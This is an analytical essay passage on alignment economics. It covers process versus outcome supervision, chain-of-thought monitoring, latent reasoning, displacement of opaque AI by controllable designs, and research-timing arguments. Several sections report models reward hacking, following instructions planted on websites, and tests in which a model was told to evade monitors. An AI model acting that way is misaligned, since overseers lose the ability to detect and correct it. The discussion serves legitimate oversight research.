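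At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, with process supervision, which grades each step, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In one of their problems, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. If the numerator is $x$, then $5x = 2(3x-7)$, so $5x = 6x - 14$ and $x = 14$. Suppose a model expands the bracket wrongly, writes $5x = 6x - 7$ and answers 7. Outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong. Process supervision marks the first lines right and the expansion wrong, so the feedback shows where the error is. It also catches solutions that reach the correct answer only because two mistakes cancel out.

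The experiment had four stages:

1. A version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions.
2. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.
3. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels, to predict whether each step was correct, and another on final answers alone.
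4. For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions. Each reward model picked its favourite, and the researchers checked the answer.

The process-supervised model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. In a made-up example, three steps at 0.95 each give 0.86, while steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 give 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

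The process-supervised model picked correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that it beat the outcome-supervised model regardless of how many solutions they chose from, and that its lead grew as the number increased. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after training, puts the gain at about 8%. The advantage also held on recent science and mathematics exams, where each method chose from 100 solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

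| Exam | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10/12 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them was unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision again did better at every training set size. An earlier study had found the two methods about equal on primary school arithmetic, and Lightman's team attributed the difference to having used many more labels.

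"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and that this could lead more developers to adopt it. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was negative but the development tax was not, because people had to label the reasoning steps, whereas a program can check final answers automatically.

The safety claim has a larger gap. The experiment trained reward models to choose among solutions and deliberately left out the next stage, reinforcement learning on the model that writes them. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision would probably make a model's reasoning easier to interpret, but they did not measure that. The experiment showed that step-by-step feedback makes reward models better at choosing solutions, but it left open whether such feedback also improves the solutions a model writes or makes them easier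 to read.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded final answers

DeepSeek tried process supervision for the missing stage and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties:

- Outside tidy mathematics, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
- A model under training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers then have to retrain the reward model, which costs computing power and complicates the whole process.

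The alternative was much simpler. For each question, R1-Zero writes 16 answers and a program gives each a reward $r_i$, mostly for being correct. The training procedure then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in the right answers more likely, including any muddled or mistaken steps, and everything in the wrong answers less likely. The score doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning.

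The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. DeepSeek agrees that process-supervised reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested. But DeepSeek found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also says its failure doesn't prove the method can't work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, still describes step-level rewards as an emerging direction and cites rStar-Math, which avoids explicit labels for each step. However, final answers became the main source of reward for reasoning models, so the negative alignment tax of 2023 did not lead to the adoption that OpenAI's researchers had hoped for.

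The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. This suggests that developers will accept a small loss in performance for readable reasoning when users notice the difference.

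### Written reasoning as a window for oversight

Even without process supervision, reasoning models write down much of what they do, in text called a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that this text gives overseers an unusual opportunity to catch misbehaviour. They proposed that an automated monitor read it and flag warning signs, so that a person or another program can block the action or look more closely. The group included more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

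This works in part because of how transformers are built. Information in a transformer passes upward through the layers, and a late result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token. A model with 100 layers that answers at once can do at most 100 layers of processing in sequence. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, each can build on the one before, and the limit rises to about 100,000. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

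Written reasoning is perhaps the best real example of a negative alignment tax, because the same change improved both capability and safety. Asking models to think aloud made them better at hard problems and put more of their work into words. Monitors have already caught models exploiting flaws in their training or following instructions planted on a website, because this behavior was often explicit in their reasoning. Reading the text has also helped researchers find faults in their own tests.

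Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this has limits. A transformer must write something down to solve a hard enough problem, but it need not write down everything relevant, and people can read the text only because models learn ordinary language in pretraining. On easier problems, models don't need to write out their reasoning but tend to do so anyway. Nobody knows whether all of the most serious harms would require long reasoning. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though a suspicious one is useful evidence that it is unsafe.

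Korbak and colleagues also warn that the opportunity is fragile. More reinforcement learning on final answers could make the text drift away from normal language, as R1-Zero's did. Process supervision, which rewards the reasoning directly, was supposed to keep it understandable, but it could make the reasoning look better while reflecting the model's actual decisions less well. They still think process supervision could improve alignment enough to justify some loss of visibility, and they advise against putting the protection of today's chains of thought above everything else.

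They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design or deciding whether to release a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a method that takes little compute, in which an ordinary language model grades chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades can reveal a decline from one model to the next, but a chain of thought can score well on both and still omit what a monitor most needs to see.

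### Reasoning without words

A new architecture could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning at all. In latent reasoning, a model carries its intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of turning them into words. This is attractive because the numbers can hold more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle hold 128,000 bits. Models can't use anything like all of that capacity, but words clearly limit how much information they can carry forward. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments with latent reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, and note that such models might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts.

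Looped transformers are a related idea. They run the same layers several times before producing each token, so a model with 100 layers that loops ten times gets up to 1,000 layers of sequential processing without writing anything. In September, Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI had used looped transformers in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, rather than because it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

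OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had put their names to the 2025 paper that called this kind of oversight fragile.

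In its safety overview, OpenAI says that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The company still calls monitorability a core goal of its research and says it takes the trend seriously. Astra may therefore be both better behaved than its predecessor and harder to check. This is worrying because the evidence for its good behaviour comes partly from the kind of checking that has become less reliable.

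The published findings don't show how much of the decline is due to the architecture. A stronger model of any kind can solve more problems without writing, and Korbak and colleagues had expected the set of tasks that require visible reasoning to shrink for that reason. Both explanations count against the fourth premise. Written reasoning was readable because of a limitation of transformers and a tendency learned from human text. Nobody had designed it to be readable, and a developer who finds another way to get the extra computation can keep the capability without the written reasoning. By the test for detachable gains, the capability gain was always separable from readability, although it took several years for anyone to offer a practical way to separate them.

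The trend isn't inevitable, since developers can decide not to use an architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. According to Fortune, he warned Pachocki that other companies might go further with such architectures even if OpenAI didn't. Under such a standard, companies would agree to accept an alignment tax rather than find a design that has none.

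### Whether understandable parts make an understandable system

Some alignment researchers object that a system might be impossible to understand as a whole even if developers keep every step readable. An engineer can know how a transistor works, how transistors form a processor, how a compiler turns code into instructions for it, and how to write the code that trains a neural network. Even after learning all these parts and how they connect, the engineer still has little idea what the trained network is doing. Similarly, someone could inspect each logic gate in a computer running a malicious program and find nothing wrong with any of them.

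The objection applies to other properties too. Harmless tools can together form a system that pursues its own goals. A large organisation can do damage that none of its well-meaning employees intended, because no one sees everything the organisation is doing. Splitting a task into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to check, but it also creates more connections between the pieces, and the problem may be in those connections.

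The dietitian's review could reach a wrong conclusion even though each step would pass inspection. Every paper the system included could be a proper randomised trial, every number could match its source and the arithmetic could be correct, but the search might have covered only journals, which tend to publish trials that found a benefit.

The best answer is that supporters of factored cognition claim people can choose to combine understandable parts into an understandable whole, as engineers do when they build very large systems with clear divisions between components. They never claimed that understandable parts are enough. On this view, the task is mostly careful engineering, and it is easier with fewer parts and with connections that carry well-defined information. In the review, somebody who understood publication bias could add a step that compares the published trials with a public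 register of all the trials researchers had started.

Critics reply that we understand complicated engineered systems less well than this suggests, and that ordinary language is a poor way to connect their parts, since people often fail to explain to each other what they want. These are reasons to expect the engineering to be difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. One defender of factored cognition thought the real problem was that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret might be much easier to build. Developments since 2023 support that worry. DeepSeek found it simpler to reward answers than reasoning steps, and developers in a hurry tend to leave out the extra checks that would make a whole system understandable.

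## Displacing opaque systems or adding to them

A controllable design could match its opaque rivals in price and performance and still replace very few of them. Suppose someone releases an interpretable model that assesses insurance claims as well as a standard chatbot does, at the same price. An insurer that already uses the chatbot for claims might end up in any of these situations:

- The insurer moves the claims work to the interpretable model and cuts its chatbot contract accordingly. This is displacement, which premise 3 assumes.
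- The insurer leaves the chatbot on claims and gives the interpretable model work that no AI did before, such as deciding which customers to investigate for fraud. Its lawyers had never let an opaque model do that. This is addition.
- The chatbot's supplier builds the interpretable model into the chatbot as a tool for checking answers. The chatbot improves, and the insurer uses it more. This is absorption.

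Some safety projects want the developers of opaque systems to adopt their work. LawZero's first product would be a guardrail for other companies' opaque models, and ARIA hopes that frontier laboratories will train on its proof tools. Such additions can do some good, since a chatbot with a reliable check on its answers is safer than the same chatbot without one. But they also give people a reason to use opaque designs more.

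### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the reduction in opaque AI use for each unit of controllable use added, where a unit could be a million tasks a month. The reduction is relative to how much opaque AI people would otherwise have used, so opaque use can keep growing even when the displacement rate is high.

Suppose there are 100 units of opaque use, each carrying one unit of risk. Developers then add 40 units of controllable use, each carrying 0.4 of the risk of an opaque unit. If $d$ is the displacement rate, total risk becomes

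$$100 - 40d + 40 \times 0.4 = 100 + 40\,(0.4 - d)$$

| Displacement rate | Opaque use left | Risk from controllable use | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 16 | 106 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 16 | 76 |

At a displacement rate $d$ of 0.25, total risk rises from 100 to 106. The break-even rate is 0.4, the same as the relative risk of a controllable unit. This rate doesn't depend on how many controllable units are added, because each one adds 0.4 of risk and removes $d$. A safer design therefore needs less displacement to break even. If a controllable unit carried 0.05 of the risk of an opaque one, 20 controllable units would need to displace only one opaque unit.

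Market share is a poor guide to total risk. At a displacement rate of 0.25, total risk rises even though the opaque share of all AI use falls from 100% to 69% and the average risk per unit of use falls by almost a fifth.

The calculation assumes that risk adds up linearly, so that 40 units of use carry 40 times the risk of one. That is reasonable for small, numerous harms, such as wrongly refused insurance claims, but much less so for a catastrophe that a single system could cause. If one very capable opaque system accounts for nearly all the danger, replacing 40 claims assistants makes almost no difference to the total risk.

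The sum can mislead even if the danger is spread evenly. Suppose each opaque unit has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each controllable unit a 0.4% chance. With 100 opaque units, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Full displacement lowers the linear total from 100 to 76, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 53%. The assumption can also be too pessimistic, because some controllable systems might detect or block harm from opaque ones. Adding those could lower total risk without displacing anything.

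### The comparison with clean energy

Nobody seems to have measured the rate at which more controllable AI designs displace opaque ones, so people argue from other technologies. In early 2025 AE Studio, which had earlier made the case for a negative alignment tax, published *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. AE Studio argues that for decades people dismissed clean power as an expensive luxury, until research, government support and mass production cut the cost of solar panels from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. In many places solar and wind are now cheaper than fossil fuels, so buyers choose them even if they don't care about the climate. AE Studio expects aligned AI to follow the same path and cites ten papers in which a safety-related technique also improved a model's performance.

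The comparison contains two claims. The first is that an alternative that starts out expensive can become cheap, and solar power is about as strong an example as there could be. The second is that a cheap alternative displaces what it was meant to replace. AE Studio says much less about this second claim, and the record is more mixed.

### How far clean energy displaced fossil fuels

The sociologist Richard York tested the second claim for energy. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used World Bank data on up to 132 countries from 1960 to 2009. In simplified form, he estimated

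$$F_{it} = \beta N_{it} + \text{controls for demand}$$

where $F_{it}$ is fossil energy per person in country $i$ and year $t$, and $N_{it}$ is non-fossil energy per person, including nuclear and hydropower. The controls keep a country from looking like a heavy user of fossil fuels merely because it is rich. If every unit of non-fossil energy replaces a unit of fossil energy, $\beta$ is −1. If non-fossil energy simply comes on top, $\beta$ is 0. The displacement rate is therefore $-\beta$.

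| What York measured | Controls | Displacement rate | Non-fossil units needed to displace one fossil unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Income | 0.089 | 11.2 |
| Electricity | Income, urbanisation, manufacturing, age structure | 0.079 | 12.7 |
| All energy | Income | 0.128 | 7.8 |
| All energy | Income, urbanisation, manufacturing, age structure | 0.219 | 4.6 |

The rates did not differ significantly between decades, or between richer and poorer countries. Nuclear power displaced the most fossil electricity, at a rate of about 0.2. Wind, solar and other renewables apart from hydropower showed no displacement, but they made up less than 4% of non-fossil energy, so York considered their potential hard to judge. He attributed the low rates partly to existing infrastructure and partly to the political and economic power of the fossil-fuel industry. In the worked example, his rates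 would raise total risk from 100 to between 107 and 113.

Some later studies agree with York. Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, found only partial displacement across 146 countries between 1960 and 2021. Displacement was greatest in countries with a middling position in world trade, possibly because some built large hydroelectric dams. Sikirica also points out that coal use kept growing after oil overtook it as the world's main fuel. What is often called a transition from coal to oil was therefore a transition only in market share.

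Greiner, York and McGee (2022) examined 109 countries in *When are fossil fuels displaced?* and again found that renewables did not replace fossil electricity one for one. Renewables did replace about an equal amount of nuclear power, which is also low in carbon. Similarly, an interpretable model might take most of its customers from verified software or other interpretable models, and so displace very little use of opaque systems.

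A more recent study, *To What Extent Do Alternative Energy Sources Displace Coal and Oil* (Liddle 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that across 40 countries, each extra unit of wind and solar electricity displaced about one unit from coal and oil. Hydropower displaced well under one unit, and nuclear power displaced little. Liddle looked at year-to-year changes, whereas York compared levels. In a growing economy, the levels of all energy sources tend to rise together, which can hide displacement. Liddle also left out national income, arguing that it drives all the energy sources and so distorts the estimate.

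His method seems better suited to the question, but the two researchers disagree partly because Liddle counted natural gas as an alternative to coal and oil, while York counted it as a fossil fuel. Two-thirds of Liddle's countries were also rich ones, where electricity use had mostly levelled off. Where demand is still growing, new wind farms may displace a coal plant that would otherwise have been built, without closing an existing one, though nobody can observe this directly. With a displacement rate of one, total risk in the worked example falls to 76.

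Electricity figures for 2025 show how much displacement depends on growth in demand. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that low-carbon generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours and demand by 849, so fossil generation fell by 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2%. It was only the fifth year this century in which fossil generation did not rise. Even with record growth in solar power, the increase in low-carbon generation only just exceeded the increase in demand, which was 2.8%. Demand for AI is growing far faster than that.

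Ember also estimates that fossil generation would have been 30% higher in 2025 if wind and solar had not grown since 2000 (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'*). That 30% is about 5,500 terawatt-hours, almost exactly what wind and solar produced that year. Ember therefore appears to have assumed that wind and solar displace fossil generation one for one, so its estimate can't serve as evidence that they do.

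The picture is worse for energy as a whole. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report that coal, oil and gas all reached record highs in 2025, while the fossil share of energy supply fell to a record low of 86.2%. That share overstates fossil fuels' contribution, because about two-thirds of their energy escapes as waste heat. Over the previous decade, wind and solar grew fivefold, but coal, oil and gas still grew by 6%, 9% and 21%. Electric cars displaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, according to Lempriere, but oil still reached a record high.

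The energy record therefore supports displacement rates from about 0.1 to about 1, a range that includes the break-even rate of 0.4. AE Studio is right that clean energy became competitive without buyers having to care about the climate. So far, though, fossil fuel use has mostly stopped growing in one sector, after half a century of support for the alternatives.

AI also differs from energy in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Electricity is the same whatever its source, so a customer loses nothing by switching to wind. But an interpretable model that handles claims well may be unable to write software, and the insurer might keep its chatbot for that reason. Developers can also improve an opaque model by training it on a controllable one's answers, which is called distillation, whereas studying a solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant. On the other hand, many AI customers can change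 models by editing a few lines of code, while a power plant runs for decades.

### How temporary support could redirect research

A clean technology may need help only until it catches up. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built an economic model of when this works. The economy makes its output from a clean input $Y_c$ and a dirty input $Y_d$:

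$$Y = \left(Y_c^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}} + Y_d^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like wind and coal power. If it is below 1, they are complements, like cars and tyres, where more of one makes the other more useful.

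Scientists in the model work on whichever technology they expect to be more profitable. Research on the more advanced technology starts from a better base, and if the inputs are substitutes, that technology also has the larger market. The less advanced technology has a higher price, but with substitutes, the base and the market together outweigh this advantage. So if the dirty technology starts far enough ahead, all scientists work on it, and the gap widens every year.

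There is some evidence that real research responds to profit like this. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of air conditioners, which became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped.

A subsidy for clean research can reverse the process. In an example with invented figures, machines account for a third of production costs, $\varepsilon$ is 4, and research improves the technology it targets by 10% a year. Clean technology starts out half as productive as dirty technology. In the model, relative profits vary roughly with the square of relative productivity, so clean research earns about a quarter as much as dirty research. To be sure of moving every scientist to clean research, the subsidy must multiply the profits of that research by about 4.4. After eight years, clean technology is slightly ahead, and scientists continue to work on it without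 the subsidy.

Delay makes this much harder. If the government waits five years, dirty technology improves by another 61%. The subsidy must then multiply profits by about 11.4 at the start and last 13 years.

Whether temporary support is enough depends on the elasticity:

- With strong substitutes (an elasticity of at least 1.5 in this example), dirty production stops growing in the long run once research has moved. Temporary support can prevent a disaster, provided the environment was in good enough condition at the start.
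- With weak substitutes (between 1 and 1.5), research still moves for good, but dirty production keeps growing. Improvements in clean technology make the whole economy richer, and a richer economy uses more of the dirty input too. The government has to intervene permanently.
- With complements, temporary support has no lasting effect on where research goes, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

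Acemoglu and colleagues think strong substitution is the realistic case for energy, if people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. They also recommend combining the subsidy with a carbon tax, because the subsidy changes the direction of research and the tax reduces pollution in the meantime. Other economists have objected that the model's own numerical results don't back up the claim that support can be temporary and reduce growth only slightly.

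In the model, premise 3 holds for AI only if controllable and opaque systems are close substitutes. They may be close substitutes in claims handling or medical triage, where the job is well defined. A proof checker is closer to a complement of an opaque system, since better opaque systems produce more proofs to check and a better checker makes their work more useful. In that case, absorption is the expected outcome, and no subsidy for proof checkers would drive out opaque systems.

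The model also assumes that better fossil technology does little to improve renewables, and vice versa, though Acemoglu and colleagues say their results survive limited spillovers. In AI the spillovers may be large, because controllable and opaque designs use the same data, training methods and often the same architecture. Developers of a controllable design can borrow whatever works in opaque systems, which helps them catch up, but opaque systems also benefit from the subsidised research. If every improvement helped both designs equally, the gap would never close. Premise 1 therefore matters here too, because support can permanently redirect research only if enough of the gain stays with the controllable design.

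The model is more encouraging when extended to two regions. Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer region alone may prevent a global disaster if the technologies are close enough substitutes. For AI, that would mean a controllable design could spread without a worldwide agreement once a few leading countries had made it good enough.

### How a technology gets locked in

Users can also entrench a technology, even if research could have gone either way. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this happens to technologies with increasing returns. As more people adopt such a technology, it becomes more valuable to the next user because engineers gain experience with it and other companies make compatible tools.

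Suppose equal numbers of cautious and hurried firms arrive in random order to choose an AI design. The controllable design is worth $100,000 more than the opaque one to a cautious firm, and $100,000 less to a hurried firm. Each earlier adopter of a design adds $1,000 to its value for every firm. At first each firm follows its own preference, but by chance one design will eventually get more than 100 adopters ahead. If that is the opaque design, its lead is worth more than $100,000, so even cautious firms choose it and the lead grows with every firm that arrives.

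Arthur proved that in a market like this one technology always takes over, and that small early events decide which. The winner may not be the one that would have served people best in the long run. The payment needed to win back a cautious firm rises steadily with the opaque design's lead, from just over $1,000 when it is 101 adopters ahead to more than $900,000 when it is 1,000 ahead. But Arthur's proof depends on returns that keep increasing. If the benefit of extra users levels off early enough, the two designs can share the market indefinitely.

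In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan used this idea to explain why most of the world's nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. In the early 1950s engineers were considering many designs, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's programme to build a submarine reactor, favoured light water because it was compact and looked quick to develop. When the American government wanted a civilian plant quickly, mainly to keep ahead in the Cold War, light water was the design its engineers knew best. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

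General Electric and Westinghouse then sold light-water plants in the 1960s at fixed prices, losing money but gaining further orders and experience. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors were better, but no other design received as much investment as light water, so there is no fair comparison. Lock-in was incomplete, since Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors and Britain went on building gas-cooled ones into the 1980s.

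### Chips, software and skills

The transformer has a somewhat similar history. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and it suited the chips of the time because it processes all the words in a text at once during training. Companies have since designed chips, software libraries and data centres around it, and many engineers have learned to tune it.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, named this problem the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. An idea wins the lottery if it happens to suit the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Most of the important ideas behind neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical only around 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker's example of a more recent idea that lost is the capsule network,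 an image-recognition design whose unusual operations run slowly on today's chips.

Some controllable designs run inefficiently on current chips. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying large, full blocks of numbers. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues built are readable because nearly all their weights are zero, but zeros scattered through a block do little to speed up a standard chip. This is probably part of why the models need so much extra compute. A chip built for sparse networks might reduce that extra compute considerably, but no company has much reason to design one until somebody wants to run such networks on a large scale.

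A controllable design avoids most of this if it runs well on existing chips. Steerling-8B does, because Guide Labs added its readable concepts to a fairly conventional network. The Mamba family, which Nvidia and others adopted, shows that a new design can succeed this way. Its developers built it around the memory of graphics chips, and for Mamba-2 they rearranged the calculation so that most of it became matrix multiplication.

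But Mamba replaced only one component of the transformer. Lock-in seems weak when developers adopt a new component within an existing design and stronger when they switch to a new design. Lock-in may weaken as AI takes over more programming, since rewriting software for an unfamiliar architecture would cost less. The cost of designing and manufacturing new chips would probably fall more slowly.

### What rules, liability and buyers could add

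York concluded that taxing fossil fuels would probably reduce their use much more than expanding the alternatives would. For AI, AE Studio recommends a gentler approach in which governments offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods, without penalising companies that don't. It would also require data centres on US federal land to reserve some computing power for alignment research that doesn't hold back capability. These measures are easier to pass into law than penalties, but York's results suggest that they would mostly add aligned systems alongside the opaque ones rather than replacing them.

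A reader of AE Studio's proposal asked whether officials could tell real alignment work from capability work presented as alignment. A subsidy for controllable designs might be easier to police than one for alignment in general. For example, inspectors could alter one of a model's labelled concepts and see whether its answers changed as the developer had predicted.

Some laws already favour systems whose decisions can be explained. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. But neither law requires a model that is interpretable by design. A lender can use an opaque model and then use a separate tool to estimate which factors mattered, though that estimate may be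 wrong. A law would displace more opaque systems if it required evidence that the stated reasons had produced the decision.

Liability raises the cost of opaque systems more directly. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, cover software. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect, a court can presume the defect and leave the manufacturer to disprove it. Disproving it should be easier for a company that can trace what its system did. The rules mainly cover injury, property damage and loss of data, so they matter more for medical devices and vehicles than for chatbots that write advertisements. Liability is also a weaker incentive when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for.

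Large buyers can insist on more than the law requires, and regulators can make a controllable design cheaper by accepting evidence from it in place of some testing. Aviation authorities, for instance, let manufacturers of aircraft software replace some tests with formal proofs, and Airbus has done so. This saves Airbus money, so it has a commercial reason to write software it can verify. A medical regulator could similarly accept a shorter clinical trial for a diagnostic model whose reasoning doctors can check, if there were good evidence that the checks catch errors.

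Customer pressure for more controllable designs would be strongest in banking, medicine and transport, where customers already have to justify their decisions. It would have less effect on general chatbots, and hardly any on the systems AI companies use internally for research. Those are often the most capable opaque systems, and they have no outside customers to ask for a different design.

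## Weighing a safer paradigm against faster progress

Research that makes a controllable design competitive may also bring forward the date when AI becomes dangerous. Premise 5 holds only if the better design does more good than the earlier date does harm. People who defend such research often argue that a project is good on balance if it advances safety more than capability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI alignment non-profit, thinks this comparison leaves out calendar time, which he expects to run short first.

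### Work that extra researchers can't speed up

Soares gives a simplified example in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Four people could work on these pieces at the same time, but adding more people would not speed up the work.

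If AGI is 26 years away, the long pieces will be finished a year before it arrives. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible work and also brings AGI two years closer. Its ratio of safety to capability looks excellent, but the long pieces will now be finished a year after AGI arrives.

The harm from losing time depends on how tight the schedule is. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it is 20 years away, the long serial work would have been late anyway. Nobody knows the real schedule, so losing a month lowers the chance of finishing in time by the probability that the serial work would have finished in that last month. If there is a 12% chance that it would finish during the final five years before AGI, spread evenly over those 60 months, each month lost lowers the chance of finishing in time by 0.2 percentage points.

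Soares thinks many people can fairly easily work in parallel on research that mostly observes today's systems, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more sequential. He compares this search for concepts to developing general relativity, and thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts that a new generation has to replace. In a companion post under the name So8res, he imagines that every promising line of research takes 30 years to succeed. The first success would then come 30 years after the first researcher started, however many others joined. He concedes that real lines of research differ in length, so extra people help at least a little.

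On this view, an interpretable model mostly speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck. Soares imagines that if AI minds were comprehensible enough, many people could study how they think. A verifiable design might help more, because it could reduce the serial work itself. If a small checker can ensure that an AI meets a specification, developers may not need a full theory of the AI's motives. But they would still need to write a good specification, which may also take new concepts.

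Soares doesn't oppose all safety research that could raise capability. He is more favourable to theoretical research on how minds and optimisation work, partly because it addresses the serial bottleneck and partly because the people who do it are unlikely to publish record-breaking systems.

### Gains that would have come anyway

One reply to Soares is that a project may bring AGI forward by much less than one would expect from its results, because others would soon have found the same improvement. ARIA, for instance, cancelled an £18 million competition after concluding that general models would by default acquire most of the abilities it wanted. Paul Christiano's wild guess is that his work on human feedback and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

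Before Christiano published that guess, a critic of his essay defending the work had estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and had credited human feedback with most of that effect. Christiano answered that people had underestimated language models and would probably have realised this by the release of GPT-4 anyway. Informed people can evidently disagree enormously about how much the same research sped up AI.

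In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture, the start-up that proposed Cognitive Emulation, objects to the general form of the reply. It argues that an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for years, that many small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own, and that small early gains compound into large later ones.

Commenters challenged the claim about compounding. If capability doubles every $D$ months and a project multiplies it by $k$ at a stroke, any later threshold arrives earlier by

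$$D\log_2 k$$

months, however far away the threshold is. With a doubling time of a year, a 1% improvement saves about five days. The gap in capability keeps widening after that, but the gap in time doesn't. A different growth curve could give a larger effect. If progress accelerates so that the time remaining is inversely proportional to current capability, the same 1% improvement ten years before the threshold saves about 36 days.

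As with human feedback, the reply that others would have made the discovery anyway also reduces the credit for a project's benefits, but not necessarily by as much. Competitors have a strong incentive to rediscover a capability they can sell, but much less incentive to rediscover a design that people can read. A project whose capability gain depends on the readable design may therefore speed up progress only a little and still meaningfully affect which design people use.

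### Help from systems that arrive earlier

Researchers may also learn more from a month with advanced systems than from a month without them. One alignment researcher who defends this view thinks most safety work done today is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the point of danger, when systems can show failures such as deliberate deception. If progress now uses up easy improvements and slows progress later, as Christiano argued about AI agents, researchers get back some of the lost time when it is most useful. The first researcher nevertheless believes faster progress went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3.

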